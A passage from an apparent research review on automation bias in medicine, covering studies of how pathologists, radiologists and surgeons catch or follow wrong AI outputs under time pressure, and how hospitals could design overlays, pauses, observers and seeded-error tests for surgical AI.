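Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave this task to 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists. Each expert estimated the percentage in 20 images. After a two-week break, they did so again for the same images with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a working model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

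| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The experts were more accurate with the AI, and the time limit seemed to reduce their accuracy less when they had it. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells. The researchers counted the AI as having misled an expert when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of this threshold, but the AI's prediction and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), 19 of the 280 with a time limit and 19 of the 280 without one. With counts this small, the true rates could still differ by about four percentage points in either direction.

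In those cases, the second estimate was wrong by an average of 19.4 points without the time limit and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the mistakes worse but not more frequent. However, each average comes from only 19 widely varying estimates, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong. It is not the chance that a wrong output misleads an expert. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 of the 560 cases, and the experts had first been right in 100 of those. They would then have switched to the wrong side in 38 of those 100 cases and resisted 62% of the wrong predictions, not 93%.

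Some of the 38 switches may also have been unrelated to the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one day might estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

Experts also switched in only 29 cases from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one, in agreement with the AI. So the AI reduced the average error even though more of these switches were harmful than helpful. This is possible because an improvement from 60% to 45% lowers the average error a lot without changing any decision, whereas a move from 24% to 27% crosses the threshold and changes the decision. An anatomical overlay can have the same weakness if it is accurate over most of its area but wrong at the edge facing an artery.

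### How far advice moves an estimate

Psychologists measure how much a person uses advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 15%, which is correct, and the AI predicts 35%. If her final estimate is 23%, she has moved 8 of the 20 points towards the advice, a weight of 0.4. If it is 27%, the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The AI has pulled her away from the truth in both cases, but only the 27% estimate crosses the 25% threshold and counts as being misled. The number of misled experts can therefore stay the same even when everyone moves further towards the advice.

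Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this ratio that always lies between 0 and 1. Its average rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the variant doesn't distinguish moves toward the advice from moves away from it. If the pathologist above had ended at 5%, further from the advice, the original ratio would be −0.5 and the variant 0.25. Ordinary variation between the two rounds can therefore look like reliance on the AI, and experts' estimates probably vary more when they are rushed.

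The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts the expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's prediction. The first estimate had a weight of 0.57 without the time limit and 0.50 with it, while the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.41 without the limit and 0.48 with it. Both of the AI's weights are probably too high, because the AI's prediction and the expert's second look at the image both depend on the true percentage and would tend to agree even if the expert ignored the AI.

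Relying more on AI under time pressure can be reasonable. If the expert's and the AI's errors are independent and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight to give the AI's estimate depends on their relative accuracy. That weight is 0.5 if they are equally accurate, 0.9 if the AI's typical error is a third of the expert's, and 0.1 if it is three times as large. In the experiment, the time limit raised the experts' unaided error from 13.6 to 15.3 points but should not have affected the model's. If the model was about as accurate as an expert without a time limit, the best weight would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56, which is close to the measured change.

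On average, then, the experts may have relied on the AI about as much as they should have. To protect themselves from its errors, they would have needed to give less weight to its worse predictions. They did this to some extent, adjusting their estimates less when the AI's prediction was further from the truth than their own first estimate, but they still moved towards it.

### How often wrong outputs mislead doctors

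An older experiment had much more dramatic results. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggestions supposedly from an AI system. These were right for the first ten mammograms, used as training, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group, and the last column below is calculated from the other results.

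| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, more often than the average radiologist in the two less experienced groups. The inexperienced radiologists gave a different answer for about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected only about 20% of the wrong ones. They may have rejected a few more wrong suggestions in favour of another wrong category, but these results give little sign that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and rejected only about 18% of the right ones, so they could tell them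 apart to some extent.

The experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can mislead radiologists with more than 15 years of experience, but its percentages are a poor guide to current products. The AI was simulated, and 30% of its suggestions in the main test were wrong, after a training set that encouraged the radiologists to trust it. As Diagnostic Imaging points out, the experiment also didn't compare reading with and without AI, so some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been difficult even without AI.

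AI can also mislead a radiologist by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at these cases less closely, with fewer and shorter fixations. This is an omission error, and the eye-tracking results suggest that the lack of a mark changed where the radiologists looked as well as how they interpreted what they saw.

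A more accurate system can mislead doctors and still help them a great deal. Leivaditis and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 clinicians judged 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it, so errors fell by about nine per 100 judgements. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6 per 100 judgements, and affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

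These studies therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because each figure is measured against a different set of cases or errors. The 7% in the pathology experiment is a share of all estimates, the 45.5% in the knee experiment is a share of the remaining errors, and the mammography results cover only cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. A surgeon deciding how far to trust her own check needs figures like the mammography ones, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the system also needs to know how often the AI is wrong.

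Telling doctors about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to protect them from its mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez considers this finding preliminary, but it fits the distinction between knowing that a system makes mistakes and recognising a particular mistake.

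Some evidence also comes from surgeons, though not during operations. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons rated the answers of five language models to 15 complex written cases in heart surgery. The surgeons then saw reference answers from experts and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% in the other direction, so they had accepted plausible but faulty answers more often than they had rejected good ones.

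An expert is especially unlikely to catch a wrong output that matches her own mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same pathology task and found that experts followed the AI more closely when its prediction was near their own mistaken first estimate. The paper also cites an experiment on recurrent ear infections, in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it. These cases made up two thirds of all errors. A surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct would face the same risk if the overlay also labelled it as the cystic duct.

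The researchers expected this effect to be stronger under time pressure, but it appeared to be weaker. Perhaps the experts were already moving towards the AI's prediction whether or not it agreed with them, so agreement made less difference.

### Why time pressure can increase or reduce reliance

Some experiments find that people in a hurry rely more on AI, as one might expect, since it saves them effort, but others find that they rely on it less. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own.

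In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues asked 47 lay crowd workers to predict whether students would pass a course. The participants practised on 15 students and then judged 36 more, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. They saw the AI's prediction before giving their own. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, creating an error that participants should have been able to recognise. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

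In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. This suggests that the extra time helped them find errors rather than just making them more suspicious. But each participant saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the true effect of time could be anything from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants gave their own answer to a spatial puzzle or a counting task, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. They were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

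The two results are compatible if people in a hurry tend to stay close to the first answer they have, whether the AI's or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest this explanation and note that none of the participants were experts in the task.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested both orders. In the second experiment, 316 lay people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to the symptoms. In 60% of cases the AI recommended the best medicine, in 20% it recommended one that worked but was not the best, and in 20% it recommended a wrong one. The researchers measured how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was not the best medicine.

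| Experiment | Participants | When they saw the AI's answer | Effect of having less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | Lay people | With the question | Rejected fewer wrong predictions: 48%, compared with 67% |
| Cao and colleagues | Lay people | After their own answer | Followed the AI less |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Lay people | With the question | Copied more poor recommendations: 59%, compared with 41% |
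| Swaroop and colleagues | Lay people | After their own answer | Copied slightly more: 44%, compared with 36% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | With the image, two weeks after their own estimate | Moved further towards the AI, but were not misled more often |

The pathologists had given their own estimates first, but they probably did not remember them two weeks later, when they estimated again with the AI's prediction already on the screen. Their greater reliance on the AI under time pressure therefore fits the other experiments in which people saw the AI's answer with the question.

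When advice was shown second, Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure slightly increased reliance, whereas Cao and colleagues found a decrease. Swaroop and colleagues point out that their timers put pressure on people both before and after the advice appeared. People who rush their own answer may be less confident in it and more willing to give it up.

Participants who saw the AI's answer with the question relied on it more under time pressure but lost little accuracy. Their average time per puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds, while their score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Without AI, participants' scores fell from 0.66 to 0.51. As in the pathology experiment, AI offset much of the accuracy lost to hurrying, even though people copied more of its mistakes.

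The effect can also depend on what people are used to. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and their reliance on the AI's poor recommendations did not rise significantly when the timers were on. Participants who had worked under time pressure kept working in much the same way after the timers disappeared. The pathologists also worked both with and without time pressure, which may have hidden part of the effect. If surgeons behave similarly, a team that gets used to an overlay during rushed operations may keep relying on it in the same way when there is time to check it.

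Another reason for conflicting results is that extra time helps only if people can use it to get better evidence. In the alien puzzles, all the information was on the screen. Participants could quickly confirm that the recommended medicine would work, but to find out whether another was better they had to go through the alternatives, which they could skip when time was short. Pathologists estimate by eye with or without a time limit, and even a few more minutes would not let them count every cell. That may be why a ten-second limit did not make them switch to the wrong side more often. A 30-second limit would prevent the surgeon in the pituitary operation from using the Doppler probe, which takes about a minute. Without a probe, she might learn very little from another 30 seconds of looking at the bulge.

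Time pressure did not increase the number of misled pathologists, but this is only weak reassurance about surgery because the decisions are of a different type. A pathologist can move her estimate part of the way towards the AI's, so greater reliance can make her errors larger without making them more frequent. A surgeon deciding whether to cut a duct can't compromise, so greater reliance would lead to more wrong decisions.

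### Ignoring correct outputs

People who rely less on AI accept fewer of its mistakes, but also fewer of its correct answers. The experts in the pathology experiment switched from their first judgement to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the predictions were correct.

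In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians worked through written cases that required open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have gained far more from it than they did, though written cases leave out the work of examining a patient and deciding what to ask.

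Doctors have made better use of AI when they could check its output at a glance. During a colonoscopy, software can mark suspected polyps on the live video, and the doctor can look straight at them. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Colonoscopy is closer to surgery than reading images at a desk is, because the doctor is handling an instrument while the marks appear. But these detection rates don't measure how well doctors dealt with wrong marks.

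Routine use of AI may also weaken the skills doctors need when they reject an output or the system fails. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The study compared the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the decline.

More experienced experts tend to rely less on AI. In the pathology experiment, the weight experts gave to the AI's prediction fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so those with more than 15 years of experience gave it about 0.18 less weight than those with under five, other things being equal. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it less. This lower reliance could reflect better judgement or just stubbornness, since it reduces the influence of good and bad predictions alike. The mammography experiment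 is more encouraging, because the most experienced radiologists rejected more wrong suggestions without rejecting more right ones.

Cao and colleagues' results suggest that time pressure can make people ignore correct AI outputs if they have already made up their minds. A surgeon who has identified a structure and is about to cut may have only a moment to reconsider when an alert contradicts her, so she may keep to her own judgement even though the alert is right. If an AI overlay had been on the screen from the start, the same time pressure might have led her to accept it too readily.

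### Time pressure and workload during surgery

Time pressure affects surgeons' work even without AI. *A commentary on 'Does speed equal quality?'* (Li and Shu, 2023) discusses a crossover trial in which surgeons and novices did four keyhole surgery exercises, including precise cutting and suturing, with and without time pressure. Under pressure they worked faster but made more errors and used more force.

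Li and Shu accept that experience helps surgeons manage time pressure, but they criticise how the trial compared the two groups. The novices had trained on the exercises, unlike the surgeons, who made more errors on almost every measure. The forces also stayed far below the 10.3 newtons needed to perforate a human small bowel. The trial is reasonable evidence that hurrying makes surgeons less precise, but not that this would injure patients. It is also relevant when a surgeon rejects an AI output, because she then has to rely on her own work, which may be worse than usual when she is in a hurry.

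A surgeon can also be overloaded when she has plenty of time. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* (Agarwal, Ang and Wong, 2026) reviews research on the mental demands of operating with a robot. Working memory is limited and holds information for only about 20 seconds without rehearsal. A surgeon who notices that the left edge of an outline looks doubtful, then spends half a minute controlling a bleed, may have forgotten her doubt by the time she returns to it.

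Fatigue adds to the problem. One study in the review found that performance worsened noticeably after about two hours at the robotic console. A systematic review found that fatigue impairs thinking more than technical skill, because experienced surgeons perform routine movements automatically but have to reason about each new patient. Late in a long operation, a surgeon may therefore be less able to question an AI output even though her hands are still steady, and her colleagues could easily miss the decline.

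It is hard to study how workload affects reliance on AI because workload itself is hard to measure. Most studies use questionnaires that surgeons fill in after the operation, which miss peaks in workload during it. Agarwal and colleagues describe a comparison of robotic and keyhole surgery in which the questionnaire showed no difference in mental fatigue, but heart-rate measurements indicated less fatigue with the robot. They note that surgeons tend to report a lower mental workload for robotic tasks in simulations, perhaps because simulated tasks are shorter and simpler than real operations. Simulator studies may therefore overestimate how much attention a surgeon can spare for checking an AI output.

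An overlay can distract surgeons even when it is correct. In a 2013 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, surgeons guided an endoscope to a target in a cadaver, some using plain video and others using video with anatomical contours drawn on it. Those with the contours reached the target more accurately but were much less likely to notice unexpected findings close to it, including a foreign body. Since the contours improved accuracy, wrong guidance can't explain the misses. They resemble the mammography results, in which radiologists looked less closely at cancers that the AI had not marked.

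In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, surgeons noticed more ureter injuries on video when they had an overlay. That overlay was designed to help them recognise the anatomy involved, while the contours in the cadaver experiment did not mark the unexpected findings. An overlay may therefore help surgeons notice problems with the structures it shows but make them less likely to notice anything else.

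None of these experiments measured how often surgeons catch wrong AI outputs while operating, or how time pressure and workload change that rate. The pathologists and radiologists judged images without operating. The lay participants had time limits but no relevant expertise, and the surgeons in the keyhole exercises were timed but did not use AI. Heart surgeons judged faulty AI answers only on paper, and trauma providers saw wrong recommendations only in an online experiment.

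Time pressure seems most likely to increase reliance on an overlay that is on the screen from the start, shows something the surgeon can't easily verify, and leads to an all-or-nothing decision. Researchers could test this prediction without risk to patients on a simulator like the one the London group used. They could extend the outline of the sella over a carotid artery in a few of the operations, and add bleeding or a second task in some of the operations. They would need to record how often surgeons noticed the error, how often they rejected a correct outline, and how close the drill came to the artery before they stopped.

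## Arranging the work so that wrong outputs are caught

A hospital can decide when surgeons see an AI output, what it looks like, what they must do before acting on it, and who else monitors it. Each choice could make wrong outputs easier or harder to catch. Most research so far has asked surgeons which arrangements they prefer, or has measured their skill, workload and trust, so a hospital has to choose partly by reasoning and then test whether its choice works.

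### Before the operation

The planning meeting is the time to ask how the developers trained and tested the model. Surgeons asked for this kind of information when Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed 20 surgeons, trainees, nurses and engineers for *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*. The interviews were about GoNoGoNet, a system that marks safe and unsafe areas during gallbladder surgery.

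The team can also agree in advance when to ignore the output. Suppose that blood or an instrument partly covers the view in 100 of every 1,000 outlines, and that the model gets 30 of those 100 wrong but only 20 of the 900 with a clear view. A surgeon who ignores every outline in a covered view avoids 30 of the 50 wrong outlines and loses 70 of the 950 correct ones, without spending time judging individual outlines. Her detection rate is 60% and her false alarm rate is about 7%. These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure real ones from its recordings. The rule doesn't help if the model makes errors equally often in clear and covered views.

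Just before each operation in the London trial, Khan, Mao and colleagues confirmed that the system was receiving the right video, drawing the overlay and responding to the pedals. A check like this can catch a system that won't start, but it can't show that the outline will be right.

Rehearsal might prepare the team for wrong outlines. Velicki and colleagues recommend simulations with incorrect prompts, corrupted data, lost navigation, and disagreement between the algorithm and what the surgeon finds. They want trainees to practise scepticism and recovery instead of assuming that they have these skills. This recommendation is not a trial result, but it is reasonable, since telling doctors that a system makes mistakes does not seem to be enough. A hospital could, at little extra expense, add a few deliberately wrong outlines to a simulator session like the London team's.

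### When the overlay appears and what it looks like

*Optimising the Usability of AI Driven Augmented Reality Displays of Critical Structures* reports how 38 neurosurgeons ranked displays for pituitary surgery in a web prototype. The prototype could mark anatomy with outlines, filled areas, heatmaps or central points. The marks could stay on, appear on request, or appear when an instrument reached a certain position. They could lie above or below the instrument. Surgeons at all levels of experience preferred outlines that appeared on request and lay below the instrument.

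An outline is probably also safer, because the surgeon can still see the bone on both sides of the line and compare them. A filled area covers some of the colour and texture she would use to check it.

It is less clear that surgeons should have to ask for the overlay. A surgeon who switches it on only when she wants help has already looked at the plain anatomy, so the AI is less likely to shape her first impression. But she won't ask for help with a danger she doesn't suspect. A surgeon interviewed by Lia and colleagues valued a warning that would interrupt someone who was "pretty much on autopilot". In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, the surgeons who noticed more ureter injuries did not have to request the overlay.

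A system could combine the two by showing outlines on request and automatically warning the surgeon near structures to avoid. This works only if the model usually finds those structures. The London model outlined less than 14% of the carotid area in testing, so a warning based on it would often have failed to trigger when an artery was near. For that version, showing outlines on request was the better choice.

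Lia and colleagues found that surgeons disagreed about when they wanted the overlay on. Some expected to switch it on briefly to confirm their position, others wanted it on continuously, and others wanted it only near high-risk areas or only for teaching. The researchers recommend letting users choose. That may help surgeons accept the system, but each setting could have a different detection rate, so a hospital would need to test every setting it allows.

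Even a display that surgeons control adds work. For *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, the London team had surgeons think aloud while using an early version on a simulator, then changed the hardware, model and interface. In the later comparison, the 19 neurosurgeons performed better with the overlay, but their average workload score rose from 22.3 to 26.4. The usability score was fairly good (75 out of 100), so the extra workload does not seem to come from an unusually clumsy design. The trial measured skill, workload and opinions of the system, but not how often surgeons noticed a wrong outline.

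### Confidence values and withheld outputs

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons one still image from pituitary surgery with an AI outline and five additions. The surgeons rated each addition, then ranked the five additions and the plain outline.

| Addition | What it shows | Average rating out of 5 | Ranked clearly above the plain outline? |
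|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | The model's certainty at each point, as colours | 4.18 | Yes |
| Certainty score | The average certainty for each structure, as a percentage | 4.08 | Yes |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the view resembles the training images | 3.80 | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 | No |
| Saliency map | The parts of the image that most influenced the model | 3.62 | No |

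Surgeons liked the certainty map because it could show them where to take more care or use another tool, such as a Doppler probe. In the invented pituitary operation, a map could show that the model has low certainty about the left edge, which the "92%" label doesn't show. However, some surgeons found the map too cluttered for live use. The score is quicker to read, but one surgeon asked whether 75% is "good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid". Another expected to accept 80% if the other scores on the screen were in the 60s and reject it if they were in the 90s. Without an agreed threshold, surgeons would have to set their own.

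These ratings show what surgeons find appealing, but not whether it helps them catch errors. The researchers drew the displays by hand with plausible values, so the study couldn't test whether low certainty coincided with a wrong outline. They also acknowledge that people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.

Certainty scores of this type measure how ambiguous an image is to the model, not how unfamiliar it is, so a model could give a high score to anatomy unlike anything in its training data. Methods that estimate unfamiliarity often run the model several times on each frame, which is hard during live surgery but practical for reviewing a recording.

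*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* describes an online trial of whether extra information about an AI model affects surgeons' trust and performance. Of the 70 clinicians randomised, all with experience of pituitary surgery, 64 finished. They outlined the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using an AI outline. The basic group (31 people) saw only the AI outline. The enhanced group (33 people) also saw labels for its reliability, an explanation of the model and earlier publications about it. The AI's performance declined with each successive clip except the last.

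| | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Median trust with the best AI outline, from 1 to 7 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Median trust with the worst AI outline | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Median trust in the final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Spread of the middle half of Dice scores when the AI was inaccurate | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The extra information lowered trust when the outline was poor but not when it was good, as a designer would want. The narrower spread suggests that fewer people in the enhanced group made large errors. However, the groups' typical performance did not differ significantly on either the best or the worst clip, so lower trust did not clearly lead to better outlines. The lower trust in the final clip is also ambiguous. If the AI outline was good again by then, the enhanced group may have stayed suspicious for too long. That group also received several kinds of information at once, so we can't tell from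 the trial how much the labels contributed.

Uncertainty displays sometimes raise trust rather than lower it. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines on spine scans with and without a display of the model's uncertainty. With the display, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. The physicians may have saved time by going straight to the doubtful areas, or they may have looked less carefully at everything else. A hospital would need to know how many errors the physicians caught to tell which.

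A system can also withhold uncertain outputs. One surgeon told Lia and colleagues that the overlay should appear only at 90% confidence or higher, while others preferred a yellow intermediate zone that would prompt them to slow down. Applying a 90% threshold to the average confidence would make no difference in the pituitary operation, because the label already shows 92%. Applying it to each pixel would remove the doubtful left edge and leave a smaller area to cut. But the same rule would also shrink the outline of an artery, making more of the dangerous area look clear. The system should therefore require high certainty to mark an area as safe and much less to mark it as dangerous. It should also distinguish "nothing found" from "too uncertain to show", since a blank screen could mean either.

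### Why explanations often fail to expose wrong outputs

An explanation can expose an error only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose an outline is right 95% of the time, and its saliency map looks sensible for 90% of right outlines and 80% of wrong ones. A sensible map then raises the chance that the outline is right from 95% to only 95.5%. Suppose instead that the surgeon uses a Doppler probe, which is silent along the edge for 95% of right outlines and 10% of wrong ones. If she hears nothing, the chance rises to 99.4%. These values are invented, but the difference between the two checks is realistic, because the saliency map comes from the same model and image as the outline, while the probe measures blood flow.

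One neurosurgeon in the study by Khan, Adams and colleagues complained that the saliency map shows which parts of the image the model relies on but not whether the model is confident. Another said that the map emphasised the most obvious anatomy over the transitions between structures, where surgery is most dangerous.

Explanations can also make a wrong output more persuasive. In a *Nature Medicine* study described by DHInsights (2026), primary care doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images. Some saw only an AI prediction, while others also saw an explanation, such as text from a language model. In some situations, the explanations did more harm than good.

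In one experiment described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, clinicians who saw explanations of the AI's recommendations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But of the 11 studies in the review that examined whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, three found over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. An explanation is more likely to help if it contains facts that the doctor can check in the time she has.

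That makes explanations more useful before and after surgery than during it. Brandenburg and colleagues note that explanations of image models can help people find the models' biases. A team that reviews 100 saliency maps might find that the model often relies on an instrument instead of the bone, and could then agree to ignore the outline whenever that instrument is in view. The surgeons surveyed by Khan, Adams and colleagues also thought that visual displays were most suitable for training after an operation and that numbers were more practical during it.

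### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A team can require the surgeon to give her own judgement before she sees the AI's. In the pituitary operation, she would say where she thinks the carotids lie and where she intends to cut, then press the pedal to see the overlay. If the overlay differs from what she said, everyone in the room knows there is a disagreement to resolve. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described working this way with chest X-rays, forming their own view, then consulting the AI and returning to any disagreement.

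Some experimental evidence supports this order. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, lay people under time pressure copied fewer poor recommendations when they answered before seeing the AI's advice.

But people who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still abandon a correct answer. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people each answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, people who had first been right changed to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the advice was right, people who had first been wrong corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42%). Overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, though the AI was right 78% of the time. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it first would have been worse.

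Seeing the AI's answer after forming their own can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed the category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2%. Some of these changes may come from looking twice, but added confidence makes an overlay that agrees with a surgeon's mistake more dangerous.

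Asking the surgeon to state her own judgement before she sees the AI's overlay takes time, and the total depends on how often she has to do it. Suppose she takes eight seconds to state her judgement and four to compare it with the overlay. Doing this before opening the bone and again before opening the dura, the membrane beneath it, would take 24 seconds. Doing it before each of 100 cuts would take 20 minutes. During sudden bleeding, even 12 seconds could be too long, and a correct warning would lose much of its value if the system withheld it until she had answered. Asking for her judgement first therefore suits a few planned decisions, but not continuous guidance or urgent alerts.

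### Pauses and a second observer

The best time for a planned pause is just before a step that the surgeon can't undo. The London team used its overlay at two such points, just before opening the bone and the dura. *Critical views for safe surgical phase progression* (Zaletel, Khan and Wijekoon, 2026) reports an international consensus on what surgeons should be able to see before moving to the next stage of pituitary surgery. With such a standard, the team can use the pause to check whether they can see the required anatomy without the overlay.

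The consensus team also tested its standard on video clips, some of which deliberately showed incomplete views. Disagreements arose only over a minority of the incomplete views, and the team attributes them to people misreading the context of short clips. That is a good result, but a mistake would matter most when the view is incomplete. A pause can also become a formality. In gallbladder surgery, surgeons recorded the critical view of safety about twice as often as reviewers found it on video. Another member of the surgical team could confirm the view before the surgeon continues. Two one-minute pauses would add only about 1% to a three-hour operation.

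A hospital could also assign someone else to watch the output. If the surgeon catches 60% of wrong outlines and an observer catches 50%, together they catch 80%, provided the observer also catches half of the errors the surgeon misses. If the same misleading anatomy fools them both, the gain is smaller. False alarms also increase. If each rejects 5% of correct outlines, the surgeon has to deal with an objection to nearly 10% of them.

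A surgeon interviewed by Lia and colleagues suggested that a trainee could operate with the overlay while a supervisor watches the ordinary view. The AI would then not influence the supervisor's impression of the anatomy. In the pituitary programme, Patient.info describes a University College London study, with a target of 30 participants, that shows the AI's information to junior doctors and nurses on separate screens. The stated purpose is to help them follow the operation and prepare for the next step. A nurse watching for that reason may not notice a wrong outline, or may not feel entitled to mention it.

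If the hospital wants an observer to catch errors, it should make this an explicit task, tell the observer which edges matter, and give them a phrase that makes the surgeon stop. The observer shouldn't have to count swabs or fetch equipment while the surgeon opens the bone. A small hospital may have nobody free to do this, in which case a planned pause is more realistic.

### Testing the arrangement with seeded errors

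A seeded error is a wrong output that testers insert on purpose, so they know when the surgeon should object. UCSF lists a trial that shows intentionally misleading predictions to clinicians assessing chest pain or breathlessness, to test whether showing uncertainty helps them recover from the errors. A hospital could run a similar test with misleading overlays on a surgical simulator.

Besides extending the outline of the sella over a carotid, the testers could remove the outline of an artery or leave an old outline on the screen after the camera moves. They should include small errors as well as obvious ones, and copy real failures where they can. They also have to decide in advance what counts as catching an error. They might require the surgeon to stop, change course or reach for the Doppler before the drill touches the wrongly marked bone, and not count a remark afterwards that the outline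 looked odd.

Suppose surgeons catch 18 of 30 seeded errors. The detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate is uncertain. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed share of errors caught, 0.6, n is the number of errors, 30, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 42% to 75%. If 72 of 120 errors were caught, the rate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to about 51% to 68%.

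The interval assumes that the 30 results are independent. If ten surgeons each saw three errors, one very careful surgeon could account for three of the catches, so the real uncertainty would be larger. Testing many surgeons on a few errors each is better than testing a few surgeons on many.

The hospital also has to count how many correct outputs surgeons reject. Suppose they reject 12 of 120, or 10%. With the invented values used earlier (a 5% error rate, 100 units of harm from a missed error, 10 from a needless rejection and 1 from the delay), checking prevents 3.0 units of harm and causes 1.95. If the true detection rate is only 42%, checking is still barely worthwhile. But if surgeons detect 42% of errors and reject 17% of correct outputs, which these results can't rule out, checking causes more harm than it prevents.

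Comparing two arrangements requires a larger test. If surgeons catch 18 of 30 errors when the overlay is always on and 24 of 30 when it appears only on request, the difference could still be due to chance. If the true catch rates were 60% and 80%, the hospital would need about 80 errors for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Simulations probably overestimate how often surgeons catch wrong outputs. Surgeons who know they are being tested look for mistakes, and the more they find, the more they expect. Making planted errors as rare as real ones would reduce this problem, but at a 5% error rate the team would need 600 outputs to include 30 errors. As a compromise, the team could scatter a few errors through ordinary training sessions over several months. Surgeons should know that training may include planted errors, and no hospital should insert errors during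 operations on patients.

### Why a low override rate proves little

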